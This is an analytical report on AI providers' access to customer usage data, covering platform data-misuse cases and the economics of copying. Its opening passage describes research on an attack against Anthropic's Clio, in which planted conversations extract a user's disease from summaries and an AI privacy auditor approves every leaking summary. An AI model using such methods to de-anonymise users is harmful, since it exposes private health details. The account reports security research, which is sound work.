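Clio's final check is a model that audits the summaries for privacy. Annamalai and colleagues gave it 163 summaries from which the attack had extracted a disease. It rejected none and gave more than half the top mark. Its explanations were that the summaries contained no names and that many people share the same age and gender, but they left out that an age, a gender and a symptom together can identify one person.

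Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic, which questioned whether the attack was feasible but acknowledged the general risk. Anthropic said it was exploring tighter limits on who can use Clio and better filters for sensitive content, both when the system extracts facets and when it writes summaries. The researchers doubt that filters will be enough without a mathematical guarantee.

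In its August 2026 appendix, Anthropic doesn't name the study, but it discusses planted conversations and calls the method "extremely difficult in practice". Anthropic announces the period it sampled only after a study ends, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act. The planted text would also have to be selected in random sampling and then get past review by software and people. Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from summaries Anthropic was about to publish. The team identified nobody, though it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

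Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit considered only attackers who read the published results, not ones who also plant conversations. They argue that as Anthropic lets outside researchers design studies, more people will know enough about a study to target it. Anthropic's point about timing is a good one for a single study with an unannounced sampling window, but it is weaker for the Economic Index, which now samples every day.

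### The price of a guarantee

The usual mathematical guarantee is differential privacy. It requires that the output of an analysis hardly depends on whether any one conversation was in the data. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one conversation, and let $M$ be an analysis that adds some randomness to its results. The analysis is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs $S$,

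$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

ε limits how much privacy can leak, and δ is a small allowance for that limit to fail. At ε = 1, ignoring δ, including someone's conversation can make any output at most about 2.7 times as likely, so an attacker who sees the output learns little about that conversation.

Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on URANIA, a system that other researchers built to do Clio's job with this guarantee. The attacker's answers had been right 100% of the time against Clio. Against URANIA, they were right 15% to 51% of the time at ε = 25 and 58% to 100% of the time at ε = 50, depending on the models. Both settings give very weak protection. At ε = 25, the formal bound allows an output to become about 72 billion times as likely. The researchers chose these values mainly for comparison with Clio's auditor and say that real systems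 typically don't use values this large. The noise still defeated most of this attack, but a better attack might succeed more often.

The protection works because URANIA sometimes names a disease that nobody in the cluster mentioned, so neither an attacker nor an honest analyst can trust what the summary says. In URANIA's evaluation, even weak privacy settings made the results substantially less useful, for example by covering fewer topics. The loss is usually greatest for rare topics, which may include a new market or a new kind of misuse. URANIA also protects each conversation rather than each person. Under the standard rule for combining such guarantees, a respectable ε of 1 per conversation becomes a weak ε of 20 for someone with 20 conversations in the data.

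### What the map is worth

All these protections apply to the published results. Anthropic's threat model for releasing data includes protecting a company's unannounced product plans, but it expressly excludes Anthropic's internal use of the tool. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* promises that Clio gives employees no access to customer-specific data and never analyses a particular customer's behaviour. But a company deciding which market to enter doesn't need information about particular customers, because it wants to know the broad pattern.

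For example, on 24 March 2026 Anthropic reported that sales outreach and trading had doubled, based on a sample from early February. Anthropic could have known this weeks before any start-up or investor. With daily sampling, its lead depends mostly on how long it waits to publish.

Outsiders also get less information than the provider when data is published, because the Economic Index reports shares of traffic, not volumes. In a hypothetical case, contract drafting grows from 1% to 1.5% of API traffic while total traffic doubles. Readers of the index see that the share grew by half, while the provider sees that the number of requests tripled and can look up what customers paid for them. The June edition likewise gives token counts only relative to the median conversation.

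The minimum number of accounts only partly protects a small developer. If only the drafting application checks cross-references in a certain way, Clio should drop that cluster. But if thirty developers draft contracts and one of them sends 90% of the requests, the cluster's growth is mostly that developer's growth, and anyone who knows the industry could guess which developer it is.

A provider can also study one profession closely. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reported that Anthropic examined 207,049 sessions from researchers on consumer accounts. Data analysis made up 33.7% of their Claude sessions, while Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their working time on it. If a task takes up much of a profession's time but few of its sessions, there may be room for a new product, or AI may be bad at the task. Success rates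 can help the provider tell which.

Publishing such findings helps competitors as well as economists and policymakers. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that competition gives providers a reason to withhold usage data even when publishing it would serve the public. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that the labs' own analyses often answer the labs' questions instead of outsiders'. It describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies, but the studies included no data from business or API customers.

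## What did investigators find about platforms using their business customers' data?

Companies that run online marketplaces, social networks and phone operating systems were serving their own competitors long before model providers were, and they too could see those competitors' sales or usage figures. Journalists, courts and competition authorities have investigated several of them. The best-documented case is Amazon, which sells its own goods on the marketplace it runs for independent sellers.

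### Amazon and the trunk organiser

On 23 April 2020 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation of Amazon's private-label business, which develops Amazon's own brands. The article, republished by Fox Business as *Amazon scooped up data from its own sellers to launch competing products*, drew on internal documents and interviews with more than 20 former employees. The former employees said staff had used data about independent sellers to develop competing products.

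The main example was a car-trunk organiser made by Fortem, a four-person company in Brooklyn. In early 2019, an Amazon employee working on new private-label products opened a sales report on the organiser and later showed it to the Journal. The report had 25 columns and covered 12 months, in which customers bought more than 33,000 organisers at an average price of about $25. It also included Fortem's advertising spending per unit, the shipping cost and Amazon's profit of nearly $4 per sale.

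A competitor could have found the price on the website and perhaps guessed the sales, but the costs and Amazon's profit were more useful. Former employees said they would "work backwards" from such figures. If Amazon already made $4 on each of Fortem's organisers, its own version was worth launching only if a manufacturer could supply it cheaply enough for Amazon to earn more than that. In October 2019 Amazon launched three similar organisers under its AmazonBasics brand.

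The article cites no document showing that anyone decided to launch because of the report. The evidence linking the two is the employee's job, the timing and what former staff said was common practice. One of them told the Journal, "We knew we shouldn't." Managers who lacked access to a seller's figures sometimes asked a business analyst to prepare a report, which one former employee called "going over the fence".

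Amazon said that it strictly prohibited employees from using non-public data about specific sellers to decide which private-label products to launch. The conduct the Journal described would break that policy, and the company opened an internal investigation. Amazon also said that store brands are common in retail and that its own made up 1% of its $158 billion in annual retail sales, not counting devices such as the Kindle. Executives at other private-label businesses said that every retailer with its own brands uses sales data, but that they had far less of it than Amazon. Fortem's organiser was still a bestseller when the article appeared, so the example is better evidence of how Amazon's staff used data than of harm to the seller.

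### When one seller counts as an aggregate

Amazon allowed staff to use aggregated data, which it defined as data on products with two or more sellers. For most products this probably hid individual sellers well enough. But Fortem accounted for 99.95% of sales of its organiser, so anyone reading the total would have known Fortem's sales almost exactly. Amazon said there had been one other seller, who told the Journal he had sold 17 units.

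Amazon counted a product's data as aggregate even if the only other seller was Amazon itself, selling off returned or damaged units. Successful products usually have some returns, so this rule could have exposed data on many products that only one outside company sold. Aggregate data on a cluster of AI requests has the same weakness if most of the requests come from one developer, because it mostly describes that developer's activity.

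The definition also affects how to read Amazon's testimony to Congress. In July 2019, Nate Sutton, an Amazon lawyer, testified, "We don't use individual seller data directly to compete" with businesses on the platform. After the Journal's article, Jerrold Nadler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, said Amazon might have misled Congress (McLaughlin, 2020). An Amazon spokesperson told reporters that it was "simply incorrect" to call the testimony intentionally misleading (Gizmodo Australia, 2020).

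Both sides could have been partly right. Amazon's stated ban prohibited employees from using data on specific sellers to decide which private-label products to launch. It did not address automated systems, aggregate data, or how Amazon priced and stocked the branded goods it sold in competition with its sellers, which were largely what the European Commission's case was about.

### What the European Commission objected to

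The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened a formal investigation into Amazon in July 2019. On 10 November 2020 it sent Amazon a statement of objections, which set out the Commission's provisional case so that the company could answer it. *Cases AT.40462* (2022), the decision that closed the investigation, summarises that case.

By then, software made most of the decisions at Amazon Retail, the part of the company that sells goods directly. Its tools drew on non-public data about independent sellers for four kinds of decision:

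- **What to sell.** Sellers' listings and sales fed into the tools that decided when Amazon should start or stop offering a product.
- **Prices.** Amazon's pricing system used data based on sellers' listings and transactions. Amazon could also check its prices against the algorithm that picks the most prominent offer on a product page, on better terms than sellers had.
- **Stock.** Sellers' figures helped Amazon forecast demand, so it was less likely to run out or over-order.
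- **Suppliers.** Amazon identified sellers that were doing well and invited them to supply Amazon instead. Each year it recruited hundreds of sellers on each national site, and they stopped selling there directly.

Suppose a small seller lists an unusual kettle on Amazon. The seller has to buy stock and pay for advertising before knowing whether anyone wants it. Amazon can see the orders, refunds and page views, and start selling the same kettle once it is clearly a success. The Commission argued that this protected Amazon from some of the normal risks of retail.

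The Commission used the term "data delta" for the information that Amazon could use and sellers could not. This information included each seller's sales, revenue, shipments, cancellations, refunds and page views. A seller could see only its own figures. The data delta excluded data that Amazon shared with sellers, such as its bestseller lists.

Amazon's tools typically used aggregated figures, but they could aggregate at any level, down to a single brand or product. In the kettle example, the total for the product would be the seller's own sales. According to the Commission, Amazon acknowledged in an internal policy that even aggregated seller information was commercially sensitive.

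The Commission also found that every employee in Amazon's retail and marketplace businesses technically had access to the central system that held data on individual sellers, although company policy allowed them to use confidential information only as far as their jobs required. The public version of the decision leaves out Amazon's own assessment of how well the policy worked, which would probably have been the most informative passage. Sellers had never received the policy, and their contract let Amazon use data on their transactions for any purpose.

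### How strong was the case?

The Commission described in detail what the software did, relying partly on Amazon's answers to its questions. Its evidence on the effects is harder to interpret. In categories such as audio equipment, household appliances and baby toys, Amazon typically made 50% to 90% of the sales while offering 2% to 15% of the products. Sellers also typically stopped offering a product once Amazon began selling it.

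One would expect this if Amazon used sellers' data to pick the best products, but one would also expect something similar from a large retailer that concentrated on popular goods, which anyone can find on a public bestseller list. In a second investigation, the Commission suspected Amazon of favouring its own offers in the "Buy Box", the part of a product page with the purchase buttons. This would have raised Amazon's sales whether or not it used anyone's data. The Commission said the effects of these practices added to each other, and the published figures don't separate them.

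The legal theory also depended on Amazon's size, because EU law forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. The Commission estimated that Amazon had held at least half of the market for marketplace services in Germany and France since 2016. It dated the suspected abuse from 1 January 2017, when it believed Amazon had become dominant. A small marketplace that used its sellers' data in the same way would not have broken this rule.

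It is unclear whether any model provider would count as dominant. The Commission looks for a large market share held for some time, and shares of spending on AI models have changed quickly. Ramzanali and Rajan, citing Menlo Ventures, note that OpenAI had half the market at the end of 2023 but 27% in 2025.

### The promises of December 2022

Amazon disagreed with the Commission's preliminary conclusions but offered commitments in July 2022 to settle both investigations. After receiving 25 comments and obtaining some changes, the Commission made the commitments binding on 20 December 2022. It did not decide whether Amazon had broken the law, because under EU rules a decision of this kind should not do so. Ramzanali and Rajan nevertheless cite the decision as a finding that Amazon gave its own retail business unfair visibility, although the passage they cite reports a preliminary conclusion.

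Amazon promised not to use sellers' non-public data for retail operations that compete with those sellers. This went well beyond its earlier internal ban. It covered automated systems as well as employees, branded goods as well as private-label products, and aggregated and anonymised data as well as figures on individual sellers. (The EU's Digital Markets Act, adopted earlier in 2022, contains a related rule.)

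Some commenters asked for technical separation of the data or for controls on who could see it. The Commission agreed that the first draft of Amazon's promise was too weak, and Amazon accepted a stronger duty to set up technical or manual controls that audit and monitor its retail arm's access. But Amazon didn't have to separate the data, so the promise restricts what Amazon does with it, and someone has to check that Amazon complies.

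An independent monitoring trustee does most of that job, working under the Commission's supervision and taking complaints from sellers. If Amazon breaks the commitments, it faces a penalty of 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of the breach. The Commission could instead fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover without proving an antitrust violation, according to EUbusiness. The data commitment lasts five and a half years, until mid-2028.

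### The British version

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its own investigation in July 2022. It suspected that Amazon was dominant, with at least half of the British market, and that its retail arm's access to sellers' data gave it an unfair advantage. On 3 November 2023, the CMA's *Decision to accept binding commitments under the Competition Act 1998 from Amazon* (2023) ended the investigation on similar terms.

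Sellers had complained to the CMA that Amazon could monitor their new products and enter the markets that did well. Some said Amazon could approach the suppliers of their popular goods, or demand a discount from its own suppliers by citing what sellers had paid. The CMA said these complaints reflected its concerns, but it didn't establish that Amazon had done these things. It closed the investigation without deciding whether Amazon had broken the law, and Amazon admitted nothing.

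The CMA explained that an authority might accept commitments because they end a case sooner and free resources for other work. But commitments also leave the facts unsettled, so a seller who suspects that Amazon copied a product can't cite either decision as proof.

The British text is more specific about monitoring. The trustee, with the help of a technical expert, may examine Amazon's algorithms, databases, records and staff as needed, and must report to the CMA twice a year. Amazon must disclose a breach within seven days of becoming aware of it. Data counts as public only if Amazon gives it to sellers free of charge, in an accessible format, and in a manner equivalent to what its own retail arm gets. Amazon could therefore keep using a figure if it shared it with all sellers on those terms. The commitments last until 20 June 2028, unless the CMA replaces them under newer powers.

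### The American case is mostly about prices

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023. When the FTC announced the suit, it highlighted different tactics from those in the European cases, which people often mention alongside it. It accused Amazon of punishing sellers who offered lower prices elsewhere, for example by burying their products in search results, and of attaching conditions to the "Prime" label, which sellers badly need. The suit is therefore unlikely to settle whether Amazon misused sellers' data.

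No court has ruled on these claims yet. The FTC and the states say Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year, while Amazon says the rules are about customer trust. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reported that both sides answered each other's main pre-trial requests on 25 November 2026, with replies due on 23 December. A judge in Seattle is due to hear the case without a jury from 29 March 2027, but that date may slip. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reported that the two sides disagreed about whether to keep it.

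The FTC and 22 states have also separately sued Amazon over how it set advertising prices, accusing it of overcharging advertisers by more than $20 billion, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*.

### Facebook and Onavo

Facebook, now Meta, monitored its rivals through Onavo Protect, a free app that promised to keep people's data safe. It acquired the app in 2013 when it bought Onavo, an Israeli company. The app was a virtual private network, which sends a phone's internet traffic through the operator's servers, so the operator can see which other apps the phone uses, how often and for how long.

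In December 2018, a British parliamentary committee published internal Facebook documents showing that the company had used Onavo's data to compare the reach of competing apps, including WhatsApp, before it bought WhatsApp in 2014. Facebook could see which small apps were growing quickly without reading anyone's messages.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued over the app, and in July 2023 the Federal Court of Australia ordered two Meta subsidiaries, Facebook Israel and Onavo, to pay A$10 million each for misleading the public. The app's store listings had not properly disclosed that Meta would also use people's data for its commercial purposes. Australians had installed the app more than 270,000 times.

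This is the firmest legal outcome in any of these cases, but it came under consumer law. The court penalised Meta's subsidiaries for what they failed to tell the app's users, and did not rule that Facebook had wronged WhatsApp or any other rival. The rivals weren't Facebook's customers in this case either, so Onavo is a better example of what usage figures can reveal than of a platform exploiting the businesses it serves.

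### Meta and its advertisers

In the Commission's later case against Meta, the company's position was closer to that of a model provider. Companies that run classified-advertising websites buy advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta runs a competing service, Facebook Marketplace. On 14 November 2024 the Commission fined Meta €797.72 million for two abuses of a dominant position. The Commission found that Meta had tied Marketplace to the Facebook social network, so that every Facebook user saw it whether they wanted to or not. It also found that Meta had imposed unfair terms on competing advertisers that let it use data from their advertising to benefit Marketplace.

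Unlike the Amazon decisions, this one found an infringement. But the second abuse was in the terms Meta imposed, and the Commission's announcement didn't describe any particular feature or decision that Meta had based on a rival's data. Meta said that it did not use advertisers' data this way, that it had built controls to prevent it, and that it would appeal.

The CMA settled similar concerns with Meta and Amazon on the same day in 2023. Meta agreed to let competing advertisers opt out of having their data used to improve Marketplace. The default matters a good deal here, because advertisers who don't know about the option stay in.

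### Google and Android

In July 2020 the technology publication The Information reported that Google employees could use an internal programme called Android Lockbox to look up how people used competitors' apps on Android phones, including how often they opened an app and for how long. The report said Google had used the programme to study TikTok in India while preparing a rival short-video service for YouTube. That October, the majority staff of an antitrust subcommittee of the US House of Representatives also said Google had set up Lockbox covertly to track competitors.

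Google acknowledged that it had such data but said the data was anonymous and that other developers could get similar figures. Google's advantage was small if other developers could get the same figures, but it may have been considerable if theirs were rougher or came later. It is unclear from public accounts which was true. No competition authority is known to have ruled on the practice.

### How strong is the evidence?

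The table runs from the firmest legal outcome to the weakest.

| Case | Data | Evidence of competitive use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onavo, Australia | Use of other apps | Strong: internal documents | **Proved**, but as misleading users: A$20 million |
| Meta Marketplace, EU | Rivals' advertising data | Mixed: terms allowed it; Meta denies doing it | **Infringement found:** €797.72 million fine; Meta said it would appeal |
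| Amazon Retail, EU | Sellers' sales, refunds, page views | Fairly strong: detailed but preliminary account of its software | **Settled:** binding commitments, no finding |
| Amazon Retail, UK | Much the same | Moderate: complaints and the CMA's suspicions | **Settled:** binding commitments, no finding |
| Amazon private label, press | One seller's sales and costs | Fairly strong: a leaked report and former staff | **Alleged;** Amazon disputes it |
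| Google Android | Time spent in rival apps | Moderate: press and congressional staff | **Alleged;** no known ruling |

The legal outcome is a poor guide to how much is known. The most specific evidence about any single product is the Fortem report, which an employee showed to a journalist, and no authority has ruled on it. The only decision in the table that found a breach of competition law gives less public detail about what the company did with the data.

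### Broad access, private rules and promises

In the Amazon cases, and apparently at Google too, access to the data was much wider than any one task required. Amazon's marketplace staff needed sellers' records to handle payments and complaints, but the retail staff who competed with those sellers could technically open the same system. Amazon's sellers and Meta's advertisers had also accepted contract terms that allowed far more use of their data than the service required, and most were too small to negotiate.

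Outsiders could not easily check whether staff obeyed internal bans. Fortem's founder learned what data Amazon had on his company only when the Journal showed him. Studying AmazonBasics' organisers would not have told him whether their designers had seen his figures, because a copy made from private data looks the same as one made from the product page. Amazon's own managers may not have known how often staff broke the rules, and the people best placed to tell them had a reason to keep quiet.

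The European and British investigations into Amazon, and the British one into Meta, all ended with promises from the companies. That may have been a reasonable deal for sellers, who got a broad ban and an inspector years before a contested case would have finished. But in the British Amazon case, the inspector reports to the CMA and sends Amazon a version without confidential material. The terms don't give sellers a copy, so they have to trust the CMA to act on what it reads. Amazon's British promise expires in June 2028.

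## What does economic research say happens when a platform can copy?

The investigations into Amazon, Meta and Google mostly concerned what the companies did with data. They did not establish how much this discouraged other businesses from making new products, a question economists have studied with mathematical models and marketplace records.

Suppose a start-up can spend 15 to develop a product that has a 20% chance of success. (The figures are invented and in millions of dollars.) A successful product earns 100, or 20 if the platform copies it, and a failure earns nothing. If q is the chance that the platform copies a success, the start-up can expect to earn

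$$0.2 \times (100 - 80q)$$

It invests only if this exceeds 15, so it stops investing once q passes about 0.31. At q = 0.4 it would expect to earn 13.6, so it would not invest, and customers would get neither the original nor the copy. A start-up that had to spend only 10 would invest until q reached about 0.63, and one that could build the product for less than 4 would invest even if the platform was certain to copy a success.

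Data on which products succeed helps a platform avoid copying failures. Suppose copying a product costs the platform 10 and brings in 40 if the product succeeds. A platform that can see which products succeeded makes 30 on each copy. If it had to guess, each copy would bring in only 8 on average, less than the cost, so it wouldn't copy. In this case, a ban on using the data protects the start-up completely. But if copying costs only 5, guessing is profitable too, and the ban may not stop the copying.

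### When a ban on using data backfires

In *Insider Imitation*, Madsen and Vellodi (2022) study this second case, in which copying is profitable on average even without private data. They suggest that the platform may already know from public sales ranks and reviews that a category is promising. They use "insider imitation" to mean a platform using its private data on sellers to decide what to copy.

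In Madsen and Vellodi's model, an entrepreneur decides whether to pay to develop a product. Nobody knows the demand until the product is on sale. The platform then sees the demand and can copy the product for a fixed cost. The platform also earns money from entrepreneurs' products, so it commits in advance to a limit on copying to avoid discouraging all of them. Madsen and Vellodi argue that a fixed budget for copying would make this commitment believable.

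If the platform may use its data, its best policy is to copy every product above some level of demand immediately and leave the rest alone. The cost of copying is fixed, so hits are the most efficient products to copy. Suppose copying costs 10, and whatever the copy brings in comes out of the start-up's earnings:

| Product | Start-up loses | Platform gains, after the cost of copying | Gain per dollar the start-up loses |
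|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 100 | 90 | $0.90 |
| Average | 20 | 10 | $0.50 |
| Mediocre | 12 | 2 | $0.17 |

The effect of a ban depends largely on the least valuable product the platform would still copy. In what Madsen and Vellodi call "experimental" categories, rare hits account for a large share of demand, so even that product is well above average and the platform is tempted to copy a lot. Under a ban, it has to copy without knowing which products are hits, and each extra copy is worth only about 50 cents per dollar of damage. The platform therefore copies less, and more start-ups invest.

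In "incremental" categories, most products have middling sales. With data, the platform copies the best products first and stops when it reaches mediocre ones that are hardly worth copying. Under a ban on using the data, the next product it copies is an average one, which is worth more than a mediocre one, so the platform copies more and fewer start-ups invest. A ban also makes start-ups less profitable to the platform in every category, so it has less reason to limit its copying for their sake. The ban therefore helps only where hits matter enough to outweigh this.

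Madsen and Vellodi propose a "data patent", which would keep the platform from using data on a new product for a fixed period. In their model, a sufficiently long data patent always produces more innovation than a permanent ban, and for several common patterns of demand a short one produces more than no rule. In theory, the best rule would give the platform data on hit products immediately and permanently withhold data on the rest. The platform would copy the hits but would no longer find it worthwhile to copy anything else. The authors acknowledge that this rule would be hard to put into practice. In the final version, published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Madsen and Vellodi (2025) maintain that flexible rules can always improve on a simple choice between banning and allowing the use of data.

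These results depend on two simplifications. Madsen and Vellodi treat more innovation as better for customers, which they justify only for markets where new products matter far more than price competition. They also mostly assume that the platform's fees stay the same, but a platform that could no longer profit from copying might charge sellers more.

Some politicians would go further and ban platforms from selling on their own marketplaces. Hagiu, Teh and Wright (2022), in *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?*, found that such a ban can leave consumers worse off, even if the platform copies products and favours its own, because it removes a competitor to sellers who could otherwise charge high prices. According to Madsen and Vellodi, the same work shows that regulation can help innovators even when everyone already knows the demand for a product. The prospect of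 being copied can deter a start-up whether or not the platform needs private data to copy its product.

### After the platform enters

Researchers can rarely see what data a platform used, so most have measured what happens when it enters a market.

*Competing with Complementors* (Zhu and Liu, 2018) recorded 163,853 products that only independent sellers offered on Amazon in June 2013. By April 2014, Amazon was selling 4,852 of them itself, or 3%. It tended to choose products with higher prices, better sales and better reviews, and to avoid those that required sellers to answer many customer questions. Zhu and Liu compared the products Amazon had started selling with similar ones it hadn't. Sellers were 6 percentage points more likely to stop offering a product after Amazon started selling it, and affected sellers cut their total range by 24% relative to others. Shipping for the products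 Amazon started selling was $1.84 cheaper, their prices were about the same, and they sold better.

In this study, entry meant that Amazon began selling the same item, so the study provides little evidence about imitation. Amazon may also have chosen products that were already taking off. Zhu and Liu calculated that a hidden factor would have to change the odds of entry by at least 30% to explain away even their most fragile product result, which is reassuring but not conclusive. They couldn't show that Amazon had used private data, because its staff could have found successful products by browsing the public website.

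*Amazon Entry on Amazon Marketplace* (Crawford, Courthoud and colleagues, 2022) used much better data and reached a more favourable conclusion. It analysed every home and kitchen sale on Amazon's German marketplace from July 2016 to May 2021. When Amazon entered a product that one independent merchant had introduced, other merchants' prices fell slightly, and the researchers found no effect on those merchants' total revenue over the next 40 weeks. Amazon was more likely than large independent merchants to choose slower-growing products that were often unavailable. This fits a strategy of filling gaps better than one of taking the most successful products.

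Amazon supplied the data and paid the researchers for their time, but had no role in the design or interpretation. The main estimates for existing products exclude cases where Amazon entered early in a product's life, because whatever was raising sales then may also have led Amazon to enter. This is a sensible precaution, but private data would be most useful to a copier in that early period. Crawford and colleagues tested whether figures that only Amazon could see helped predict its choices, so their study comes closest to examining the use of data. But they used only totals across merchants and couldn't tell whether anyone had looked at an individual seller's figures.

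The start-up in the opening example reacts to the risk of a copy before any copy exists. Wen and Zhu (2019) measured such reactions among Android developers in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*. Google had usually followed Apple into the same kinds of app, so when Apple released an app on the iPhone, Android developers with similar products had reason to worry. They studied three cases: flashlights, podcasts and Guided Access, an iPhone feature. Compared with unaffected developers, those under threat reduced innovation on the affected apps by 5.1% and raised their prices by 1.8%. They also updated their other apps 4% more and released 3% to 10% more new ones. The threat seems to have led developers to move investment to other apps more than to reduce it.

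Google's entry into photography had the opposite effect on existing apps. Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2016), in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, compared photography apps with other Android apps in the three months before and after Google released Google Photos in May 2015. They counted an update as major if its release notes described new features or content. In the published version, based on 6,620 apps, they estimate that Google's entry made major updates 9.6% more likely. The most likely reason is that Google's app drew users' attention to the whole category, which brought other developers customers and feedback. The effect was larger for bigger and more diversified developers. Google had rarely entered its developers' markets before, so the study doesn't show what happens once developers expect it to.

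Developers who make apps for Apple's platforms expect Apple to copy them. They call this "sherlocking", after Sherlock, an Apple search tool that took over the functions of an independent app called Watson. Leyden (2026), in *Sherlocking*, examined 23 cases between 2016 and 2021, using similar Android apps for comparison. The share of existing apps that were free fell by about 10 percentage points, and the average price rose by $0.70, mostly because free apps started charging. Leyden found no clear change in how many new apps appeared, and many individual markets showed no significant effect. Prices rose much more when Apple built a feature into the phone's operating system ($1.17) than when it released a separate app ($0.15).

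The studies of Android and iPhone apps measure the effect of a platform's entry, or the threat of it, not the effect of its private data. If Apple had chosen its 23 markets by reading public reviews in its own app store, Leyden's results would look the same. So they can't show what a ban on using private data would change.

### The case for letting platforms copy

Copying usually benefits customers once a product exists. A start-up with no rivals can charge a lawyer far more than its costs, and competition from a copy limits that price. The threat of copying may also keep some products from being built, but the evidence of that loss is weaker than the theory might suggest. Developers under threat from Google moved to other projects, and some of the work they dropped, such as more flashlight apps, may have been wasteful duplication.

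The evidence on price is less favourable to this view. Rivals' prices fell slightly in the German study, barely changed in Zhu and Liu's, and rose in Leyden's and in Wen and Zhu's. Customers may still have benefited, because a feature built into a phone costs nothing extra, but the remaining independent apps didn't generally become cheaper.

*Hybrid Platform Competition* (Li, Li and Luo, 2026) uses a theoretical model of rival platforms and finds that they add their own products mainly to attract buyers, not to displace sellers. A ban on using data could apply to these decisions too. *A Competition Law & Economics Analysis of Sherlocking* (2024) points out that proposed bans may cover any business decision that relies on business users' data, whether or not it leads to a copy.

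In AI, the argument against worrying about data goes further. The claim is that traffic data isn't a lasting barrier to entry for new competitors, because more data soon adds little to what a provider knows about broad patterns. Suppose 5% of requests involve contract drafting. A provider that samples a million requests can estimate that share to within about 0.04 percentage points, and a small rival with 10,000 requests can get within about 0.4 points. Both would learn that there is a large market for drafting tools. OpenAI's early lead in traffic also didn't secure its position, if Menlo Ventures' estimates of its falling market share are right.

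This is a good argument about how much traffic a provider has. It is less convincing for rare uses, because a new product that accounts for one request in a million will probably not appear in the small rival's sample. It also doesn't address copying from a single customer. The drafting application's instructions fit into one request, so even a provider with little traffic can read them.

### From sales figures to working instructions

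In Madsen and Vellodi's model, the platform's data shows which products are worth copying. A model provider that handles a developer's prompts can also see part of how the product works, which could make the product cheaper to copy. If copying cost 1 instead of 10 in the table above, then for each dollar of damage the platform would gain 99 cents by copying a hit, 95 by copying an average product and 92 by copying a mediocre one. It would hardly matter which product the platform chose, so sales data would be worth little and hiding it would not have much effect.

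A ban on using prompts would work differently, because it would keep the cost of copying higher. Madsen and Vellodi's equations imply that when copying costs more, the platform copies less and more start-ups invest. Their warning that a data ban can backfire therefore applies much more to a provider's usage figures than to its customers' instructions. However, it is uncertain how much the instructions save a copier. A capable provider might write equally good ones in a few weeks, and it would still need to win over the law firms.

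Usage figures may also be more valuable in AI than on Amazon, because applications built on a model have no public bestseller list. This makes copying without usage figures less likely to be profitable, which is when a ban works best. But news of funding rounds and a few conversations with customers can partly replace such a list.

The shopping studies may overstate the harm for another reason. Amazon decides which offer a shopper sees first, and Apple decides what comes with the phone, but a model provider usually has no such control over how a law firm finds drafting software. It does control the price and quality of the model its rival depends on. If it also builds contract drafting into a chatbot that lawyers already use, the situation is closer to Apple's built-in features, which had the larger effects.

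Developers can also often use another provider's model. *Competing with the platform* (2024) reports that after Apple released its Files app, developers who also worked on another platform changed their positioning, while those who depended on Apple committed further to their existing positioning. A developer that leaves a provider stops sending it new instructions, but the provider's competing product stays on the market.

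In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) modelled an AI industry in which two competing developers adapt one provider's model using their own data. The provider charges developers to adapt and run the model, so it benefits when they invest. Qian and colleagues found that policies that increase price competition between developers help consumers only when the costs of computing or preparing data are high. Otherwise, thinner margins can lead developers to invest too little in quality. The developers compete with each other, not with the provider, so the results don't show what insider imitation would do. But they suggest that if a copy lowered prices, quality could suffer.

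A start-up that fears being copied can conceal information instead of giving up. Zhu and Liu suggest that Amazon's sellers conceal who their suppliers are, and an AI developer could conceal its instructions by running an open-weight model on its own servers. In the opening example, a start-up facing q = 0.3 expects a profit of 0.2. If spending another 2 on its own servers eliminated the risk of a copy, its expected profit would rise to 3. The provider would then no longer see that traffic, including any misuse in it.

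## Have model providers used what they see against their customers?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all entered markets their customers already served, and Anthropic has cut off or blocked rivals' access to its models at least three times. There is much less public evidence that a provider has used a customer's API traffic to copy that customer's product. A provider can enter a market or drop a customer without learning anything from that customer's data, though critics often discuss all three practices together.

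### Entering a customer's market

The clearest case is coding. Anthropic launched its own coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, when programmers were already using Cursor, an application built largely on Anthropic's models, and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. Brookings calls Cursor one of Anthropic's best customers. It cites an estimate from research firm CB Insights that the three companies now split more than 70% of the market roughly equally. OpenAI sells a coding tool called Codex, and Google has two, Gemini Code Assist and Antigravity.

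The legal and financial tools that Anthropic released in February 2026 are mostly plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its application for office work, and they automate routine document work. Brookings thinks investors probably overreacted when they sold shares in established software companies, because most law firms and banks will still want an outside company to check the software they depend on. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* also lists Claude Design among the company's own applications, so a design start-up that builds on Claude may now be competing with its supplier.

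Providers also enter markets by buying companies. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) report in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that OpenAI has been buying application developers in coding, personal finance and health, and that Google is expanding in the same way. They also report that SpaceX, which owns the model developer xAI, had signalled that it would probably buy Cursor.

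According to Brookings, providers are expanding because the leading models are becoming hard to tell apart, which limits what they can charge for them, and because they need income from applications to pay for their data centres. This explanation doesn't involve customers' data. Anthropic could also see from the market that Copilot and Cursor were popular. Its API records could have shown more precisely how fast coding was growing and what programmers asked for, but entering the market would have made sense without them. Ramzanali and Rajan report that when a reporter asked Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, about competing with API customers, he called it a "delicate question for all of the labs".

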